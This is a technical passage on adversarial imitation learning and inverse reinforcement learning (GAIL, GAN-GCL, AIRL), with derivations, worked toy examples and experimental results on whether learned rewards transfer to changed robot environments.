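Guided cost learning produced a cost function that its inventors advised discarding on hard tasks. In the same year, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon at Stanford asked why a learner should recover a cost if the engineer only wants a policy. Their method trains the policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, an idea they took from image generation.

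### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and a discriminator D(x) estimates the probability that x is a real example and not a generated one. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's guesses and changing the generator so that the discriminator mistakes its samples for real ones. If real examples have density p(x) and generated ones q(x), the best possible discriminator is

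D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The best discriminator assigns 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. When the generator reproduces the data exactly, p equals q and the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely. This guarantee is lost with neural networks because, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the game no longer has the convex structure that the proof needs.

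### Matching the expert's visits

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. For the charging robot, these numbers are the same as the feature expectations (1, 0.9 and 8.1), because each feature marked one place. An occupancy measure determines its policy, because the probability of an action in a state is the share of visits to that state in which the robot takes that action.

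They then asked which policy an engineer gets by running maximum causal entropy IRL and training a policy on the resulting cost. Let ψ(c) be the penalty that the IRL step puts on a cost function c. The answer is the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy. The function ψ* is the largest value, over all cost functions, of the learner's expected cost minus the expert's minus the penalty. So the two-stage procedure implicitly looks for a policy whose visits are close to the expert's, and the choice of penalty decides what counts as close. The proof treats the cost and the policy as opponents in a game where the order of moves makes no difference, much like Syed and Schapire's.

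Several methods are special cases. If the penalty allows only weighted sums of known features, with weights of length at most 1, ψ* is the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng minimised in 2004. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Because a few demonstrations leave most state-action pairs unvisited, exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting them too.

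Ho and Ermon chose a penalty in between, which allows any negative cost function but penalises those that give the expert's actions a cost close to zero. With this penalty, ψ* measures how well the best classifier can separate the two sets of state-action pairs. They called the resulting method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Its objective, with D(s, a) as the probability that a pair came from the expert, is

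min over π, max over D, of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

(Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability that the pair came from the learner.) The number λ sets how strongly the method favours random policies. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
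3. Improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

For step 3 they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. If the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, the procedure converges to the expert's occupancy measure, according to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025).

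### Few demonstrations, many simulated steps

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true cost, and each demonstration contributed only about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives results for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations on six tasks, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. "Linear features" is a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching that uses the same policy network and amount of simulation as GAIL.

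| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Linear features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 / 25 | −4% / 84% | 21% / 17% | 101% / 108% |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1% / 95% | 100% / 93% | 101% / 100% |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0% / 24% | 54% / 65% | 73% / 102% |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39% / 77% | −46% / −118% | 76% / 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13% / 59% | 53% / 54% | 107% / 108% |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82% / 98% | – | −61% / 89% |

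On the half-cheetah task, GAIL matched the expert with about 200 state-action pairs, while behavioural cloning did worse than random. The exception is Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random on Reacher, and a small entropy bonus helped but left it well behind cloning.

In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) offer a partial explanation for the good results. They study a method closely related to GAIL on a class of problems modelled on locomotion, and prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the expert. The bound does not grow with the length of the task.

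Some of the scores may overstate how well GAIL imitates. Its reward is positive at every step, so in tasks where a fall ends the run, a robot collects more reward by staying upright. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding that in Hopper, a fixed positive reward until the run ends is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Half-cheetah runs don't end early, so GAIL's result on that task is better evidence of imitation. The demonstrations were also artificial, and Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones.

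GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The half-cheetah run used 25 million simulated steps, about as many as TRPO needs to learn the task from the true reward. A physical robot would need two weeks of continuous motion to take that many steps at the peg insertion task's rate of 20 commands per second. Guided cost learning, with its linear models of the dynamics, needed minutes on the physical arm.

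Training can also be unstable. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) describe oscillating scores and prove that GAIL's training cannot settle on a perfect imitation when λ is above zero. Once the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, every action gets the same reward, so only the entropy bonus affects the policy, and it makes the policy more random than the expert. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, so this problem did not affect most of their results. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned GAIL and related methods in a common set-up and recommended considering non-adversarial methods first. Researchers still build on adversarial imitation, for example in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026).

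### Why GAIL leaves no usable reward

The commuter from the maximum entropy example takes the short, middle and long routes to work on 50%, 30% and 20% of days. Suppose GAIL learns to imitate her, treating each route as a single action. The table shows the reward −log(1 − D) from the best discriminator at three points in training.

| Learner's current mix | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
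| One third each | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.49 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the learner takes the short route too often, that route gets the lowest reward, even though it is the commuter's favourite. Like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the reward reflects the learner's current error. When the learner matches the commuter, the error is zero and the reward is constant, so a new policy trained on it would learn nothing about her preferences. If a new road opens that neither she nor the learner has taken, the theory does not determine the discriminator's output there.

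Stopping early would not solve this. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best discriminator compares two occupancy measures, and both depend on the dynamics. A reward taken from it therefore depends on the training environment. GAIL returns a policy, and the engineer discards the discriminator. This is enough to match the expert, but it leaves no reward to re-optimise if the robot or its surroundings change.

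### A discriminator that contains the policy

In November 2016, Finn and colleagues, now including Paul Christiano, showed how a discriminator could keep the reward. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p / (p + q). But q is the density of the learner's own behaviour, which an engineer can calculate from the policy. They therefore put it into the formula and left only the expert's part to be learned:

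D(ζ) = exp(f(ζ)) / (exp(f(ζ)) + q(ζ))

Here ζ is a whole trajectory and f is a learned score. For any policy, the discriminator is optimal when exp(f) equals the expert's density p. In the notation of guided cost learning, f(ζ) = −c(ζ) − log Z, where c is the cost network and Z is now a trainable parameter.

Training this discriminator turns out to perform the guided cost learning update. The discriminator's loss is −E_p[log D] − E_q[log(1 − D)]. Raising f by a small amount changes log D by (1 − D) times that amount and log(1 − D) by −D times it, so the gradient of the loss is

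−E_p[(1 − D)∇f] + E_q[D∇f] = −E_p[∇f] + E_p[D∇f] + E_q[D∇f].

The last two terms cover the demonstrations and the policy's runs together. If E_μ denotes the average over an equal mixture of the two, they add up to E_μ[2D∇f], where

2D = exp(f) / (½exp(f) + ½q).

This is an importance weight, the model's density divided by the estimated density of the mixture. Substituting f = −c − log Z gives the gradient for the cost network:

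E_p[∇c] − E_μ[2D∇c]

Guided cost learning has the same gradient when the demonstrations are among its samples. The only difference is that the 2016 robot experiments estimated the density of the demonstrations with a fitted Gaussian, while the method here uses the current model exp(f). The gradient with respect to log Z is 1 − E_μ[2D], which is zero when the weights 2D average 1 under μ. Z is then the importance sampling estimate of the partition function.

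The policy's objective matches as well. Finn and colleagues give the policy the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log q. Its average is −E[c(ζ)] + H(q) − log Z, so maximising it means minimising expected cost minus entropy. Guided cost learning uses the same objective to improve its sampler, and the policy trained to imitate the expert also serves as the sampler for estimating the partition function.

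### One route in numbers

The commuter takes the short route on 50% of days. With a cost of 1 per unit of length, the maximum entropy model gives that route a probability of 0.665. If the policy still picks routes at random, q is 0.333 and the discriminator outputs 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.333) = 0.666.

When the problem is treated as classification, her trips raise the route's score f with a force of 0.5 × (1 − 0.666) = 0.167, and the policy's trips lower it with a force of 0.333 × 0.666 = 0.222. The net force is 0.055 downwards.

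In guided cost learning, her trips raise f with a force of 0.5. The route makes up ½(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.417 of the mixture and has a weight of 2 × 0.666 = 1.332, so it lowers f with a force of 0.417 × 1.332 = 0.555. The net force is again 0.055 downwards, which is the right direction because the model had overestimated how often she takes this route.

If f can take any value for each route, the updates balance for the short route when exp(f) is 0.5. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6, and the policy's reward for that route is positive, so the policy takes it more often. Once the policy matches her on all three routes, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, just as in GAIL. But f still ranks the routes in her order of preference, with values of −0.69 for the short route, −1.20 for the middle and −1.61 for the long.

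### What the equivalence proves

Finn and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same gradients and the same optimum. At that optimum, exp(−c)/Z equals the expert's trajectory density, and the policy produces the same distribution. They do not prove that alternating updates converge to it. The optimum fixes only the total cost of each trajectory, up to a constant, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

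The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics are random, the transition probabilities still cancel in the discriminator, but the 2008 model's bias towards risky actions remains.

The method needs a policy whose density can be computed, and such a policy could instead be fitted directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that this can work poorly when the policy is too simple for the data. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A policy with a single Gaussian over steering angles, fitted by maximum likelihood, would centre on the obstacle. A policy trained against a flexible cost would tend to settle on one side, which loses some variety but avoids a crash.

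The argument is sensible, but the paper contains no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine, who knew of no earlier practical implementation, built one in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and named it GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning).

### The trouble with whole trajectories

GAN-GCL's discriminator classifies whole trajectories, and its log-odds, f(ζ) − log q(ζ), sum contributions from every time step, so small errors can accumulate. If the policy already matches the expert, the discriminator should output one half. But if f is too high by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the log-odds are too high by 10, and the discriminator assigns a probability of 99.995% to the trajectory having come from the expert. Fu and colleagues attribute very poor learning to the high variance of such whole-trajectory estimates.

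They also found that a discriminator trained on trajectories overfits easily. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps contain 2,000 state-action pairs but only 20 trajectories, few enough for a neural network to memorise. The network can then separate the expert from the learner by incidental details of those trajectories, so its score for a new run gives the policy little guidance. A single score for the whole run also doesn't identify which of the 100 actions was the mistake. Fu and colleagues therefore kept the policy's density in the discriminator but applied the discriminator to one state-action pair at a time.

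## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017)

Fu and colleagues called their method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In its first form, it is GAN-GCL with a discriminator that classifies one action in one state:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The algorithm learns the score f, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under the learner's current policy. The engineer can calculate π(a | s) directly if the demonstrations record actions as well as states.

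### What the score converges to

As in GAN-GCL, the policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to

f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The policy therefore maximises the total of f plus its own entropy, which is the 2010 maximum causal entropy objective with f as the reward.

For any fixed policy, the best discriminator makes D / (1 − D) equal to the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's visits for each state-action pair. Writing ρ_E(s) and ρ(s) for how often each of them visits a state, and π_E for the expert's policy, this gives

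f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ(s)).

The second term raises the score of states that the learner visits too rarely. It disappears once the learner behaves like the expert, leaving f equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this training minimises the KL divergence of the learner's visits from the expert's. When the two match perfectly, the policy's reward f − log π is zero everywhere, as uninformative as GAIL's constant reward, but f itself still varies between actions.

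In the maximum causal entropy model, log π_E(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the expert's advantage. Because V is a soft maximum, this advantage is negative even for the best action if the expert sometimes takes a different one.

Fu and colleagues show, in a derivation that leaves out discounting, that the discriminator's gradient equals the gradient of maximum causal entropy IRL when the policy is optimal for the current f. Kang points out that the step from trajectories to single transitions is a local approximation. AIRL classifies each transition by its own term in the trajectory's log-odds. An exact classifier would have to account for every history that could lead to that transition.

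### Why an advantage transfers badly

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor with two exits. Going left leads to room A, where the reward is 1, and going right leads to room B, where the reward is 0. The reward in the corridor is also 0, the run ends after one step in either room, and the discount factor is 0.9.

In the corridor, Q is 0.9 for left and 0 for right, so V = log(e^0.9 + e^0) = 1.24. The entropy-regularised expert goes left with probability exp(0.9 − 1.24), or 71%. AIRL's learned score for the corridor is therefore −0.34 for left and −1.24 for right.

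Now suppose a builder swaps the exits, so that left leads to B. The learned score is still higher for left, and a new policy trained on it goes left 71% of the time. Its average return under the true reward is 0.26. Choosing at random would return 0.45, and an entropy-regularised policy trained on the room rewards would return 0.64.

Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. The score for "left" already includes the benefit of reaching A, because that was where left used to lead. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows why replanning doesn't help. For any policy π that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function. Setting v to zero gives the reward log π. An agent trained on this reward gains nothing by looking ahead, because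 every state has the same value.

An engineer could get this reward without an adversary by cloning the expert and taking the logarithm of the clone's probabilities. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward. The first form of AIRL is therefore an imitation method whose final reward contains the same information as a cloned policy.

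### Separating reward from value

With deterministic dynamics and a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential is V. The shaping did harm in the corridor because the score depended on the command, and so used the next state that the command *used* to produce. Fu and colleagues therefore gave the score the same structure as the advantage and made it depend on the actual next state:

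f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are separate functions, and the discriminator learns both at once. The intention is that g will learn the reward and h will learn the value function, so that the engineer can keep g and discard h. For the corridor, the correct split has g equal to the true reward and h equal to 1.24 in the corridor, 1 in A and 0 in B:

| Transition | g(s) | γh(s′) | −h(s) | f | Expert's probability |
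|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to A | 0 | 0.9 | −1.24 | −0.34 | 71% |
| Corridor to B | 0 | 0 | −1.24 | −1.24 | 29% |
| A to end | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| B to end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The scores are the same as before, so the discriminator does equally well. But if an engineer trains a new policy on g after the exits are swapped, the robot will prefer the right-hand exit, which now leads to A.

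The full algorithm is short:

1. Collect expert demonstrations, and initialise the policy and the functions g and h.
2. Run the current policy and record its transitions (s, a, s′).
3. Train g and h by logistic regression, so that D is high on the expert's transitions and low on the policy's.
4. Set the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which is f − log π.
5. Improve the policy on this reward with any policy optimisation method, and go back to step 2.
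6. At the end, keep g as the learned reward. To transfer it, train a new policy on g in the new setting.

Like GAN-GCL, AIRL needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a separate estimate of how likely each demonstration was.

A reward trained only against the latest policy can stop penalising the behaviour of earlier ones, which makes it hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm kept its old policies for much the same reason. In their continuous control experiments, Fu and colleagues kept g simple by making it linear, and used a small neural network for h.

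The choice of optimiser in step 5 may affect the learned reward. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue against using soft actor-critic, a popular optimiser that adds its own entropy bonus. They calculate that it adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the policy, and hence on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy afterwards. Their calculation assumes an expert who maximises reward without an entropy bonus, unlike the expert in Fu and colleagues' model. But a simpler reason to follow their advice is that AIRL's reward already contains −log π, so another entropy bonus would count the entropy twice.

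### When the split is unique

Writing f as a sum of two parts does not guarantee that training will find the right parts. Fu and colleagues want the learned reward to be disentangled with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, meaning that it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set.

The paper then defines the training environment as decomposable if every state is linked with every other. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to both in a single step. Links also chain, so if A is linked with B and B with C, then A is linked with C.

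The paper's main theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the training environment is decomposable. Under these assumptions, if IRL finds a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in that environment, this reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The proof is easiest to follow for AIRL with deterministic dynamics. Let δ be the error in the reward, g − r, and let Δ be the error in the value function, h − V. The learned split and the true split must give the same score on every possible transition, so

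δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.

Only the last term depends on the next state. So if a state can lead to both A and B, Δ must be the same in A and B. In a decomposable environment, chains of such pairs link all the states, so Δ equals the same constant c everywhere. Then h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c, so AIRL recovers the true reward up to an added constant.

The condition fails in the corridor example. Rooms A and B are linked because the corridor leads to both, but the corridor itself is not linked to either room because nothing leads to it. The end of the run, counted as a separate state, is also unlinked.

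The existing links determine the difference between the rewards of A and B, which is enough when the exits are swapped, but they don't determine the corridor's own reward. AIRL could return g = 5 and h = 6.24 for the corridor without changing any score in the table. If the robot later gains a "wait" command, waiting in the corridor forever is worth 50 under this reward and going to A is worth only 5.9, although under the true reward the robot should go to A.

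A wait command during training would have prevented this error. If the robot can wait in the corridor, the corridor leads to itself as well as to A and B, which links all three. If it can also wait in A, that links A with the end of the run. Fu and colleagues mention the general remedy of adding self-transitions to an environment in which every state can eventually reach every other. The charging robot's environment is also decomposable because the hall leads to itself and the doorway, and the doorway leads to itself and the charger.

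The charging robot's optimal demonstration gave only two inequalities, but a full reward can now be recovered because the expert's randomness provides additional information. In the entropy-regularised model, how often the expert chooses a worse action shows exactly how much worse it is. If the expert almost never chooses that action, there is very little data about the difference, however many demonstrations of the preferred action the engineer collects.

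### The leftover constant

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all runs last equally long, but many robot tasks end when the robot succeeds or falls. In theory, the state after the end also receives the constant at every step, forever. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, software often wrongly treats the reward after the end as zero.

Suppose the charging robot's runs end at the charger, and AIRL returns the true reward plus 2. The hall and doorway now give +1 per step and the charger gives +2. If the software keeps adding the charger's reward forever, driving there is still optimal. If it stops adding rewards when the robot arrives, driving earns 1.9 in total and waiting in the hall earns 10, so the retrained robot never charges. The primer suggests learning a reward for the state after a run ends or, when comparing algorithms, using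 tasks of fixed length.

### Why the action has to go

Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must also depend only on the state. Their proof uses a robot that repeatedly chooses between a good state and a bad one. Its learned reward is attached to the commands, so when the commands swap effects, the robot visits the bad state every round.

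A shorter argument leads to nearly the same conclusion. Under some possible dynamics, every action leads to the same next state. If the true reward depends only on the state, all actions are then equally good, so a disentangled reward must assign the same value to each and cannot depend on the action.

The reward can, however, depend on the next state, which the theorem as worded rules out. For example, Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping term depends on the actual next state and preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. In principle, an engineer could transfer all of f, as long as g depends only on the state and h is evaluated at the state the robot actually reaches.

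### Random outcomes

Fu and colleagues prove exact recovery only for deterministic dynamics. When transitions are random, they describe f(s, a, s′) as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, because it uses only the next state that occurred, while the advantage averages over all possible next states.

Suppose the corridor's left exit leads to A 80% of the time and to B otherwise. The expert now goes left 67% of the time, and the advantage of left is −0.40. With the true reward and value function, f is −0.22 when the robot reaches A and −1.12 when it reaches B, so its expected value equals the advantage. But the discriminator classifies one transition at a time, so even against a perfect imitator it would output 0.54 for a left turn that reached A and 0.33 for one that reached B, although the correct output for both is 0.5.

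No other choice of g and h would fix this. Going right always leads to B, with an advantage of −1.12. A left turn that ends in B has the same start and end states as going right, so f must be the same for both, although their advantages differ. Logistic regression will produce a compromise, and g is then not guaranteed to be the true reward.

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) replaces h(s′) with its average over the next states predicted by a learned dynamics model. The score can then equal the advantage, up to errors in the model. Kang argues that this allows the discriminator to learn the correct answer, although other answers remain possible.

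A robot in a middle room illustrates Kang's point. "Wait" keeps it there, while "roam" takes it to the left room, to the right room or back to the middle with equal probability. The side rooms lock behind it. The true reward is 0.1 per step in the left room and 0 elsewhere. Consider a second reward of 0.1 in the left and middle rooms and 0.2 in the right room:

| Room | True reward | Second reward | Error in value, Δ |
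|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

The average of Δ is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 after roaming and also 1 after waiting. The two rewards therefore give the same policy, and no amount of data on this expert could distinguish them. If the robot later learns to steer, it will go left under the true reward and right under the second.

The middle room leads to all three rooms, so the environment is decomposable, and both rewards depend only on the state. The main theorem's stated conditions therefore hold, but its conclusion is false. In the proof, Fu and colleagues infer that all next states must have equal potentials, but when outcomes are random, only the average potentials must be equal.

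The example adapts one from Zhang and colleagues, who propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. Kang requires the outcomes of different actions to vary enough that only a constant Δ has the same average under all of them. An engineer would need to know the dynamics to check this, and AIRL cannot enforce it.

### Rewards that depend on effort

A state-only reward suits tasks where the goal is a place or a configuration, such as a robot on its charger or a plate in a rack. In many robot tasks, how the robot acts also matters. The cost function in guided cost learning included a penalty on motor torques, and the Stanford helicopter's reward penalised abrupt changes in the controls.

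Suppose a gentle push and a hard push both close a drawer, but the hard push earns 1 unit less reward because it takes more effort. An entropy-regularised expert pushes gently 73% of the time. AIRL with a state-only g gives both pushes the same score because they start and end in the same states, so a robot retrained on g has no reason to prefer the gentle one. In a plain imitation benchmark with a simulated running half-cheetah, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 892, while a version whose g could depend on actions scored 1,840. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks.

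Adding the last command to the state lets a state-only reward include effort, but it can break the links between states that recovering the reward depends on. If the charging robot's state records both its place and its last command, the states it can reach fall into two groups with no link between them. "In the doorway after driving" and "in the hall after waiting" form one group, and the remaining three states form the other.

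If g also depends on the action, as g(s, a), the original ambiguity returns in full. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns. With 16 states and 4 actions, the size of the smallest tasks in Fu and colleagues' experiments, there are 64 rewards to find. The expert's policy gives only 48 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 16 free choices, one for each state's value. Restricting the reward to states cuts the number of unknown rewards to 16, which is why the restriction can work when the dynamics are suitable.

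*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a reward on states and actions and bases the potential on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. This gives a principled way to choose among the possible splits. But unless empowerment equals the expert's value function up to a constant, g includes the difference and remains a shaped reward.

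### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. Kang prefers this approach because it allows rewards to depend on actions and does not require deterministic or decomposable dynamics.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that combines an anchor with AIRL. In the study, readers of serial fiction decide after each chapter whether to continue. Leaving has a known reward of zero and leads to a final state whose value is also zero, so the score for leaving is −h(s). Since this score equals the log-probability of leaving, the value of each chapter can be calculated directly from the share of readers who leave.

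For example, suppose 20% of readers leave at one chapter and 10% at the next. The values are −log 0.2 = 1.61 and −log 0.1 = 2.30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading the first of these chapters is

g = log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.69.

Most readers continue even though this chapter's own reward is negative, because they want to reach the next one. The advantage alone, log 0.8 = −0.22, could not have shown whether they were reading for this chapter or for the next.

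Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about the anchor gives wrong rewards, and may give wrong predictions in new settings, even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Readers can always stop reading and lose little, but it is harder to find such an action for a robot. Switching off the motors might have a reward of zero for a wheeled robot in a hallway, but not for a helicopter in flight.

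## Experiments on whether the learned rewards transfer (2017 to 2026)

The theory of AIRL assumes perfect classifiers and unlimited data, so researchers need experiments to find out whether a reward learned by a neural network transfers. Most experiments re-optimise the learned reward, as the guided cost learning tests did, but in a simulator. The researchers freeze the reward, change the environment, use the reward to train a new policy from scratch, and score that policy by the true reward, which was hidden from the learner. A policy trained directly on the true reward in the changed environment gives a ceiling for the score. A policy copied from the original environment shows whether the change was large enough to matter.

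The new policy has to start from scratch because the old one may have retained corrections that it learned from earlier versions of the reward and that the final version would not produce. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the old policy the sampler and the new one the relearner. They argue that if only the sampler behaves well, the method has learned a policy and used the reward only as a means of training it.

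### AIRL's own tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action taken in one state earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities. Planning with the state-only reward was as good as planning with the true one, while planning with the state-action reward was only slightly better than acting at random.

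The second test was a small maze in which a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that reached the goal consistently. New policies trained on state-action rewards took the old path, which was now blocked, and a policy copied from GAIL also failed. The goal did not move, so a reward that only marked its location was enough to pass.

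In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then changed the robot by shrinking and disabling its two front legs. The intact ant moves forwards by running sideways, but the damaged one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned this gait and scored 130.3. The policy copied from GAIL did not move forwards and scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

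AIRL's reward therefore transferred partially, with a score about 41% of the ceiling when measured from zero. Measured from the copied policy's score, AIRL covered about half the distance to the ceiling. GAN-GCL scored below −43 with either kind of reward, but it had not learned the original task well, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

### Imitating well and transferring well

Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL purely as an imitation method, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change of environment. In these experiments, they let g depend on the action.

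| Task | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 460.6 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-cheetah | −670.7 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL each did better on two tasks, so learning a reward hardly hurt imitation performance. The experts were policies that Fu and colleagues had trained with TRPO on the true reward. None of the demonstrations came from people, either in these tasks or in the transfer tests.

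Qureshi, Boots and Yip compared the two versions of AIRL on imitation and transfer in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On the intact ant, the state-action version imitated much better, scoring 646 against 271 for the state-only version. The order reversed on the crippled ant, where policies retrained on the state-action reward scored 46 and those retrained on the state-only reward scored 176. Selecting a reward by its imitation score would therefore have given the one that transferred worse.

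### Repeating the ant test

Qureshi and colleagues were testing their own empowerment variant of AIRL. Their transfer results, averaged over five trials, were as follows.

| Reward used for the new policy | Maze | Crippled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| Empowerment variant | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 | 46.1 |

The state-only reward reached 41% of the ceiling on the ant, closely replicating the original result, while the empowerment variant reached 81%. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the true reward's penalty on large torques, which a state-only reward leaves out. The ant trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

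This success is consistent with the theorem that only a state-only reward can transfer to all dynamics. The experiments covered only two mazes and two ants, a small sample of possible dynamics, and a reward with some leftover shaping can still work under particular dynamics.

David Venuto, Doina Precup and colleagues reported further gains in *oIRL* (2020), a version of AIRL that learns several sub-policies, called options, with a reward for each. On an ant with one shortened leg, oIRL with four options scored 167.1, ordinary AIRL 134.3 and the true reward 335.4. These scores are little evidence about whether the learned rewards transfer, because the team moved the trained policies to the new environment without retraining them. They do show that a copied policy can still work after a mild change to the ant's body, so a test with a mild change may not distinguish a good reward from a good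 policy.

Arnob got worse results on the ant in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Policies trained on the learned reward solved the shifting maze, with high variance, but failed on the altered ant. Arnob suspected that the original ant test was easier than it looked. By his account, Fu and colleagues had enlarged the ant's two working legs while shrinking the others, which may have helped the new policy learn.

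Zhang and colleagues instead blame the optimiser. Several of the disappointing results, including Arnob's, came from versions of AIRL that used soft actor-critic while learning the reward. Zhang and colleagues expected this to cause poor transfer, on theoretical grounds, and tested it. On four standard imitation tasks, soft actor-critic learned faster and scored higher than proximal policy optimisation. But the rewards learned with it transferred poorly in five further tests, three with altered mazes and two with altered ants, one of which had legs twice the normal length. Rewards learned with proximal policy optimisation worked nearly as well as the true reward in all five tests, as long as soft actor-critic trained the new policy.

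With proximal policy optimisation in both stages, the results were good in the simplest maze but fell behind in the other tests. The frozen reward was equally good in both cases, so retraining can fail because the optimiser is too weak rather than because the reward is wrong. This makes the 41% figure harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues used TRPO for both the learned and the true reward, so the comparison is fair, but a stronger optimiser might have narrowed the gap.

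Training time also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the maze reward was ready after 4 million steps, while the ant reward was still changing then and needed about 9 million. To check whether their results depended on exactly when training stopped, they also retrained on rewards saved at five random points late in training and got similar results.

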